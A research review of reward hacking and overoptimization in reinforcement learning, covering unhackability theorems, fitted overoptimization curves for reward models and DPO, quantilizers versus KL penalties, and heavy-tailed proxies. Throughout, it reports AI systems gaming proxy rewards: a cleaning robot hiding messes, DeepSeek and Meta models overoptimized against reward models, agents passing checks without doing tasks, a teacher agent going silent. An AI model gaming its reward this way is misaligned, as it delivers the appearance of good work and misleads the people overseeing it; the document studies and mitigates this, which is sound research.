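This is an instance of the paper's main theorem, which applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset. Roughly, this means the set contains a policy whose action probabilities we can adjust slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and if two linear functions increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other.

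The same problem arises if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, because that set also contains an open subset. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the gold reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected the finite-set theorem by adding a missing condition that excludes sets whose action frequencies all lie on a single line.

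Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommended using them only to train policies in a controlled setting and validating those policies before deployment. They also conceded that their definition was "arguably too strict", because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the only offending policy is one that training would never find, such as a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. Hackability therefore shows only that optimization could do harm.

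### When optimization turns harmful

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same linear structure to explain why gold reward often rises before it falls. It represents each policy as a point η, whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a flat-sided shape called a polytope, and each reward increases in one fixed direction across it.

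A simplified version of the cleaning robot shows the mechanism. Its battery holds three units of charge. Cleaning a room uses two units, and hiding the mess in a room uses one. The gold reward is the number of rooms cleaned, and the proxy is the number of rooms that look tidy. At first, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to clean and hide in equal amounts, until the battery runs out with one room cleaned and one mess hidden. After that, the proxy can rise only if the robot cleans less, because each room it stops cleaning frees enough charge to hide the mess in two others. It ends with no rooms cleaned and three messes hidden. The proxy has gone from 0 to 2 to 3, and the gold reward from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

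The turn comes where the path hits the edge of the possible. Up to that point, any proxy less than 90 degrees from the gold reward improves both. At the edge, training has to slide along the boundary, and this may lead away from the gold reward. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping in time if the designer knows that the angle is at most θ. Training stops at the first policy π_i for which the next step satisfies

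$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance, and the last term is the length of the proxy reward written as a vector. In the robot example, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The gain is 1.41 before the turn and 0.45 after it, so the rule stops training at the turn. If the designer had known that the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.37, and training could safely have continued.

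In small simulated environments, the gold reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The rule prevented every drop, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it protects against every gold reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. It also needs a reliable upper bound on θ, and its guarantee doesn't hold if the true angle is larger.

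### A definition relative to ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues rejected unhackability as too restrictive and proposed a definition based on how designers choose proxies. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as human driving, and picks a measure that works for it. So they required a proxy to correlate with the gold reward across the situations and actions that arise under a *base policy*. This requirement excludes perverse cases, such as a "proxy" that is the gold reward with a minus sign. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less gold reward than the base policy.

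They tested the definition on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, RLHF and a small grid world. In all five, the proxy correlated with the gold reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint made the gold reward lower than the base policy's. For insulin dosing, the gold reward fell from −72,600 to −599,000.

The definition also led to a remedy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the improvement in gold reward, which shrinks as the policy visits situations that were rare under the base policy. Penalizing such visits raised the insulin result to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training directly on the gold reward. Penalizing only changes in actions brought no improvement over the base policy. Slightly smaller doses are a minor change at each step, but over time they take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

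### The taxonomy against the definitions

Later theory mostly builds on the strict definitions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the 2022 definition to systems that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, where a policy that looks better in the model can be worse in reality. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and that even a finite set does not guarantee safety in general. Laidlaw and colleagues instead replaced the definition to fix specific faults in it, and their replacement led to a method that an experiment could have shown to fail.

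People use the taxonomy mainly to describe and interpret. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses it as background for case studies of real-world metrics. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* uses the taxonomy's terms to state the limits of its theorem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* goes through the four kinds to interpret its measured curves, and excludes the adversarial kind because its 2022 models were too weak to use such strategies.

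The four kinds overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that they "often occur together". The blocked on-ramps are extremal, because human drivers almost never behave that way, but also causal, because the cars raised average speed in a way that did nothing for commutes. The taxonomy also doesn't predict anything by itself. Its only claim is that there are at least four mechanisms, so a failure that fitted none of them would be added as a fifth.

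The best reply is that experimenters can use the kinds to decide what to look for. If a reward model has a causal problem with length, padding an answer should raise the answer's score but not people's opinion of it. A regressional error should shrink when a second, independent judge scores the top-scoring answers. An extremal failure should appear only outside the range where the designers checked the proxy, which makes it harder to anticipate. If the problem is adversarial, the model's behaviour should change when it can't tell how it is being scored. These are real predictions, but each comes from a hypothesis about a particular proxy, and the taxonomy only helps to suggest that hypothesis.

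The different kinds of Goodhart failure also require different experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says causal failures should look much like regressional ones in its data, so a researcher who sees gold reward stop rising would still have to pad the answers to find out whether length was the cause.

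## Measured curves of reward overoptimization

A developer with an imperfect proxy reward needs to know how far to optimize a model against it before the answers get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this for language models in 2022 and fitted formulas to the results. Later researchers used their experimental design to study other training methods and how the amount of preference data affects the results.

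### A reward model in the role of the human

Plotting true quality against optimization takes many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for checking, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model only to measure the results.

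They optimized with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, and with best-of-n, which draws n answers to each prompt from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the initial policy.

Best-of-n has a simple formula for this divergence. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Keeping the best of n makes that answer nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. If no two answers tie, averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers gives

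$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

with natural logarithms here and below. Best-of-16 therefore has a divergence of log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. Even best-of-60,000 reaches only about 10 nats.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the average gold reward, measured in standard deviations above the initial policy's average. The fitted formulas are

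$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which gold reward initially rises, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the formula can't be right very close to that point.

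Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. Best-of-16 then gains 0.99 standard deviations of gold reward. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers per prompt and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. The first 16 answers therefore provide most of the benefit, and the decline after the peak is so slow that losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy, because each step starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in the experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

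The researchers chose these formulas by trial and error, so it matters that one of them passed a test on new data. They settled on the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which is a practical drawback because the proxy score is the one a developer can see.

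The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy reward model. For best-of-n, both change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α is nearly the same at every size and only β falls as the proxy grows, so a larger proxy mainly makes the peak later and higher. More preference data also helped, but the researchers found no simple rule for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

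Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so KL can't be used to compare how much the two methods optimize. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without improving it, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

### The curves and the four kinds of Goodhart's law

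Gao and colleagues interpreted their constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, and the gold score rose more slowly from the start. Gao and colleagues attributed this difference in slope to the regressional kind, which is hard to distinguish from the causal kind in these data. They attributed the β term mostly to the extremal kind, because optimization produces answers increasingly unlike the proxy's training data.

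The argument for an extremal effect is that independent, normally distributed noise can't make gold reward fall as the proxy score rises. But heavy-tailed noise can, as the theorems on tails showed, and the paper acknowledges that its noise assumptions might be wrong. The mapping is therefore plausible, but the curves alone can't confirm it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) attributes overoptimization mainly to errors among the highest-scoring answers. A proxy with such errors can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows.

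The mapping does lead to a prediction about retraining. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh data before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Retraining thus adds βd log k to the gold reward but does not reduce the regressional loss contained in α. The researchers did not test this and expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

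The researchers also advised caution in extrapolating the scaling laws, because the laws might break down once models became capable of adversarial overoptimization. A smooth curve from weaker models would not show where that breakdown begins.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on people's choices between answers without first building a reward model. It makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely, relative to a reference policy. Overoptimization may still occur, even though there is no separate proxy to exploit.

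Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of gold reward, they used the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

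Under loose constraints, the largest models often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization, so the decline is not inevitable over the range tested.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The rise and fall therefore also occurred with direct methods, but the data could not show which of the two formulas describes it.

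The cause may also be different. A prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, and a dataset might contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. A policy that gives A and B half the time each minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that always gives C, which nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues argued that real preference data leave the choice of policy open in the same way, but on a huge scale, because they cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. In a small simulation, all three methods shifted probability to sequences absent from the data.

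### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 paper left open how far a developer should optimize with a given amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

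Their model treats choosing an answer as picking from a collection of independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. Each possible answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, while the optimized policy can use all M comparisons but may move only K nats from the reference. They proved that the average gain Δ satisfies

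$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives two limits, the first from the KL budget. Very high rewards are rare under the reference policy, and a policy only K nats away can't make them much more common. For any positive t, this limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2, and minimizing over t gives a bound of σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data give the policy no information about any other answer, so it can't expect to beat the best of the relevant answers in the data. The expected maximum of N independent normal rewards exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N), and a slightly more careful version of this calculation gives the limit.

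Aouad and colleagues showed that the bound is nearly tight by building a dataset with comparisons between every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers. Choosing the best available answer from this group achieves the bound up to a constant factor. Both results also hold when the labels contain random mistakes.

The law implies steeply diminishing returns from data. Doubling the achievable gain means raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The law also suggests setting the budget K to grow like log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget leaves available improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The right starting budget is unclear, however, because p is an idealized measure of how far comparisons carry over between prompts, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons,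 log(pM) is 12.6 if p is 1 but only 8.0 if p is 1%.

The experiments followed the 2022 design with larger models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion or 4 billion parameters. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000, then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. They optimized by best-of-n and by exponential tilting, which gives more weight to answers with higher proxy scores and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

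With noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is strong evidence against growth as fast as √M or M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and log M and √log M are almost linearly related over this range. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better than log M by a statistically significant margin. When the researchers added random errors that flipped about a third of the labels, the fits fell to about 95% or 96%, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy.

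In the theory, a comparison helps only if one of the same answers is available again, but none of the experiment's test prompts appeared in the training data, so every improvement came from the proxies' ability to generalize. The probability p represents that ability but doesn't explain it. The fits also concern the peak's height, so they don't directly test the advice about K, which concerns the peak's position.

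### Unlimited optimization of a fixed reward

The fitted curves cover only the range that was measured. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy without limit. The proxy depends on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

They compared two kinds of ignorance. A robot with a random policy falls over and does neither good nor harm. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function does everything it can to bring about whatever that function happens to favour, which may look nothing like the present world. They defined a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold V† that lies between these two levels. Avoiding it requires the proxy to contain a certain amount of information about what the designer really wants:

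$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here p_att is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. ε is a small number slightly above the value of optimizing an arbitrary reward, and Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x. The KL factor reflects how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome. The first factor counts the alternatives the designer needs in case that outcome turns out to be impossible.

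The bound depends entirely on these numbers. If V† is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p_att is one in a million, the designer needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues had far more extreme cases in mind, such as an agent that maintains a company's software. They suggested that specifying one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives.

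The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models generalize, as the results on new prompts show. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, and the requirement stays as large if all the outcomes in a group are possible or impossible together. This condition is strong, and the paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalization to future work. The result makes the worry precise, but it can't show that a reward model trained on ordinary data would lead to catastrophe.

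They also proved a more hopeful result, which they called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, any positive amount of information is enough for some proxy, optimized to some limited degree, to produce a better result than no optimization. This matches the rising part of the measured curves. The theorem proves that a safe amount of optimization exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

### A simulated human and short answers

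The gold model makes these experiments affordable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends it as a reasonable simulation because a small proxy approximates a large gold model much as a large reward model approximates an even more complex human. But the gold model approximates people only roughly. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), a follow-up to the work on direct methods, it reached 75.2% accuracy on held-out preference data.

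The set-up also excludes mistakes that people and reward models share. Gao and colleagues gave the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. People approved, so a gold model that copied their judgements perfectly would have given it a high score too. The curves measure the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the additional gap between the labels and what people actually want. Proxy and gold models may also make similar mistakes, in which case the gold score would stay high after a person's opinion had fallen.

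Aouad and colleagues also used short tasks, capping answers at 1,024 tokens, roughly several hundred words. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and never trained a policy against the proxies. Because that model could not learn to exploit a proxy, their experiment provides little evidence about the adversarial behaviour that the 2022 paper warned about.

### What laboratories do with the curves

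Researchers have adopted the experimental design. *APLOT* (2025) uses it to test a new kind of reward model. Its proxies choose among n answers to each of 300 prompts, a gold model with 27 billion parameters scores the choices, and the best-of-n formula converts n into KL. With a good proxy, the gold score should keep rising as n grows. *GOPO* (2026) borrows the KL budget to compare models of different sizes. Its budget is the KL divergence that a model with 1.7 billion parameters reaches after 500 training steps. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters reach it in about half as many steps.

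*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chat model that Meta developed for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained reward models on preference data and users' behaviour, then measured each new version's effect on engagement in week-long trials with real users.

Version 12 was overoptimized for the reward model. On prompts from users, its win rate against the previous version, as scored by the reward model, was 70.7%, while successful versions had typically scored between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%. In the live trial, the measure of how many people engaged barely changed, and the measure of how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. Meta's team then decided to keep the win rate on user prompts below 65% and aim for 60%. The next three versions followed this rule, and engagement rose again.

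This case shows the same rise and fall outside a simulation, with real users in place of the gold model, although engagement is itself only a proxy for what is good for them. It also changed how a company trained its models. But the team based the limit on its experience with successful and failed versions, and expressed it as a win rate instead of a KL divergence. One failure is also weak evidence for a threshold as exact as 65%.

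The Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with the same problem by limiting how long it trained on rewards from preference models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the final stage of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model lasted 1,700 steps and used these rewards only in the last 400, because the developers had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The paper shows a run in which the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. In an earlier stage, the developers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty did not keep the model within a fixed distance of where it started.

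Both companies therefore limited optimization against learned rewards, and both reported the kind of failure that the curves describe. There is no evidence in either case that the company used the fitted formulas to decide when to stop. A company would need a gold reward to estimate α and β for its own model, and if it could collect enough human judgements for that, it could use them to look for the peak directly.

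Much training now also avoids learned rewards where possible. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward reasoning in mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the answer. It said such rewards were more reliable but hard to construct for tasks like writing. The 2022 formulas describe errors in a learned reward model, so there is no reason to expect them to hold when a program checks the answers.

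Reward hacking can still occur, because a system may satisfy a check without doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests for this in agents that use tools. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model but learned mainly by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. The paper links that kind of training to reward hacking, but the comparison can't isolate the cause because all training after the base model differed. To plot a Gao-style curve for such agents, researchers would need a gold reward for long tasks, and a second reward model is a less convincing substitute for a human judge on long tasks than on short answers.

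## Quantilization and the KL penalty in fine-tuning

Developers who don't know where a reward model stops being reliable can still limit how hard they optimize against it. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a way to do this, the quantilizer, and proved a limit on the harm it could cause. RLHF developers usually rely on the KL penalty instead. Both methods keep a system near behaviour that people already trust, which is why a participant in the forum exchange could say quantilization was in use. But Taylor's proof doesn't cover the KL penalty, which has a different origin.

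### The quantilizer and its bound

MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. A system that maximizes expected profit would crash the market if doing so were profitable, because its utility function doesn't include crashes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, such as the trades a human might make, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these trades by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximizer that considers only trades a human might make.

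Within the top fraction, each action is 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, except that an action straddling the cut-off may get less. Every other action has probability zero. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) for any action a is therefore at most γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a cost that the utility function leaves out, such as the damage from a crash. If the cost is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

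Choosing from the top 1% of actions causes, on average, at most 100 times as much harm as following the base distribution γ. The designer needs to know only that things seldom go wrong under γ, not what might go wrong.

Taylor also proved that no strategy does better than a quantilizer if it must keep the expected cost within 1/q times the base cost, whatever the cost function is. Such a strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, because the entire cost might fall on that action. A quantilizer gets the highest expected utility under this cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

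The bound is much weaker for a system that quantilizes many decisions separately. Suppose a human trader takes a risky step 10% of the time, and six risky steps in a row crash the market. If the steps are independent, the trader crashes the market once in a million six-step attempts. But if the risky step always looks the most profitable, a system that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 takes it every time and crashes the market. Quantilizing whole six-step plans lowers the risk to at most one in 100,000, but the system has to rank whole plans. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that the results depend strongly on the choice of γ.

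Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared the guarantees of quantilization, pure optimization and pure imitation under different kinds of proxy error. Quantilization has the best guarantee when the proxy may overestimate true performance by any amount but can underestimate it only by a limited amount. If only overestimation is limited, either pure optimization or pure imitation has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

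Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading proxies: a simulated hopping robot, a car between two hills, and a pinball game. Reinforcement-learning agents gamed the proxy on all three. The hopping robot's proxy rewarded leaning forward, for example, so the agent leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents on every task. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, even though pinball was the only task that met the guarantee's conditions. The experiments therefore support limiting optimization more than they support the theorem, which applies to an exact quantilizer and not to a neural network trained to approximate one.

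### The KL-penalized objective

A quantilizer has a sharp cut-off, whereas RLHF charges a price for moving away from the reference policy. The trained policy π maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r is the proxy reward and λ is again the penalty's strength. The best policy has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

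Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can prove this by solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only if π equals π*. So training should multiply each answer's probability by exp(r(y)/λ), then rescale. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

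Best-of-n returns one of n draws from the reference policy, so if a single draw is a disaster with probability p, the chance that best-of-n returns a disaster is at most np. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap on risk as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, whatever the proxy.

Its typical answers, though, can look like those of KL-penalized training. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) studied a simplified language model that generates each symbol independently. As the answers get longer, best-of-n approaches the best policy within a KL budget if n is the exponential of that budget. The paper only conjectured that the two also agree on atypical answers, the ones that matter for rare disasters. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the result extends to Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before.

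### A one-in-a-million disaster

Suppose the base distribution produces a disaster once in a million draws. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces it with probability at most 1 in 10,000, even if the disaster scores highest on the proxy. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, because everything it might choose is 100 times as likely as under the base distribution.

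Now allow another policy the same 4.6 nats. It can put probability α on the disaster and otherwise behave like the base distribution, for a divergence of

$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{10^{-6}} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-10^{-6}}$$

With α at 38%, the first term is about 4.9 and the second about −0.3, which together use up the budget. The policy can therefore cause the disaster more than a third of the time, 3,800 times as often as the quantilizer at its worst. This is possible because KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of the change in probability. Making the disaster 380,000 times as likely contributes only 12.8 nats in the 38% of cases where it happens, and the average also includes the other 62%.

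Whether training produces such a policy depends on the proxy. If all other answers score the same and the disaster scores 13.3λ higher, the formula for π* gives exactly this policy. When λ is 0.1, an advantage of 1.33 points is enough.

A developer could match the quantilizer's worst case by cutting the KL budget to about 0.00036 nats, but that would allow almost no improvement. If proxy scores are normally distributed, such a budget can raise the average score by at most 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 for picking from the top 1%. The KL penalty does guarantee that an answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, but language models normally give every possible text some probability. The KL penalty therefore keeps the idea of staying near a trusted distribution without the quantilizer's guarantee.

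### Where the penalty came from

Penalizing divergence from a prior policy is older than quantilizers. It belongs to KL control, a branch of control theory that dates back to at least 2007. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied this penalty to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. They first trained a network on 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules of music theory. In the original network's melodies, 63.3% of notes were in excessively repeated stretches. Reinforcement learning reduced this to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

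The penalty was meant to preserve what the network had learned from real songs and to keep its output varied. Jaques and colleagues also argued that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", which is close to Taylor's reason for quantilizing. For example, before they added further penalties, their molecule generator could earn reward by repeating a single atom.

At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues brought the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained versions of GPT-2 on people's choices between texts and credited the KL constraint to Jaques and colleagues. They used the constraint to encourage variety, to keep the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model was valid, and to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote strings of repeated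 and misplaced words. For the two writing-style tasks, they adjusted the penalty to reach a divergence of 6 or 10 nats.

One of the researchers' mistakes showed that coherent text need not be safe. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce only that, however innocent the prompt. The penalty still kept the text fluent, but it didn't stop a kind of output that should have been rare from becoming the only kind. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

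Neither paper cites Taylor. Informal influence is possible, since Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2019 paper and it discusses AI safety. But the papers trace a line from control theory through music generation to language models, which is enough to explain the penalty without quantilizers. People could also reach the idea by themselves, as Carey points out that researchers had independently rediscovered quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned model of the world. It is therefore more likely that developers arrived at the penalty independently. The forum's account, that developers adopted the penalty because their models became incoherent, is mostly right but leaves out the concern about the reward model's validity.

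### Proxies with heavy tails

The disaster example works only if the reward favours the disaster. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy's scores have heavy tails, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence.

Suppose the reference policy's scores have a power-law tail, where the chance of a score of at least t is 1/t³. A new policy copies the reference except that it scores at least t with probability 10/t. This raises the average score by more than 10 for any large t. The KL divergence is about 0.15 nats when t is a thousand but only 0.0003 nats when t is a million. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e⁻ᵗ, the same change gives a divergence of about 9.9 nats when t is a thousand, and raising t further doesn't reduce it.

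Such a policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time. If its extreme scores come from errors in the proxy, the optimization doesn't improve true quality. Kwa and colleagues named this result "catastrophic Goodhart", though the term refers only to the lack of improvement. A quantilizer can fail in the same way, as the earlier theorems on tails imply, but its cap on unforeseen harm still holds.

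The researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. The scores looked approximately normal in most tests, including the one on text written by a language model. The researchers also searched for token sequences with high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart was therefore unlikely for these models. The researchers warned that future rewards might have heavier tails, and noted that a bounded reward would prevent the problem.

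### References that only imitate people

A language model's reference policy predicts what people would write, so a policy can stay close to it without staying close to people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell, gives a simple reason. Suppose people never do X, but the imitation of them does it one time in a thousand. The people's KL divergence from the imitation is only 0.001 nats, and a policy identical to the imitation has zero divergence from it. But that policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does X.

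Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates, with more weight on shorter programs. For any hypothesis, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts actions aimed at near-maximal reward. Its program needs only a few extra instructions, mainly to describe the event and the reward and to search for a good policy. If these take Δ bits, the second hypothesis has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Data from before the event can't change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict it equally well.

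When the event happens, the imitator therefore still predicts that people might maximize reward. An agent that switches to reward maximization incurs a one-time KL penalty of roughly Δ bits and can then continue indefinitely. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that are unprecedented, and the paper proves that this number falls extremely slowly.

No real language model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a similar weakness appears in practice. With Mixtral as the reference model, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies and had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a transcript of 256 tokens. It learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Empty replies counted as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. Starting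 this pattern used much of the budget, but continuing it used very little. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the reference model's better than those of the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent with 20 nats was silent even more often, although its average divergence per token was lower. Developers who watch only the average per token could miss a change like this. The experiment showed that a fairly tight KL budget can allow behaviour very unlike a human teacher's. It didn't test the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

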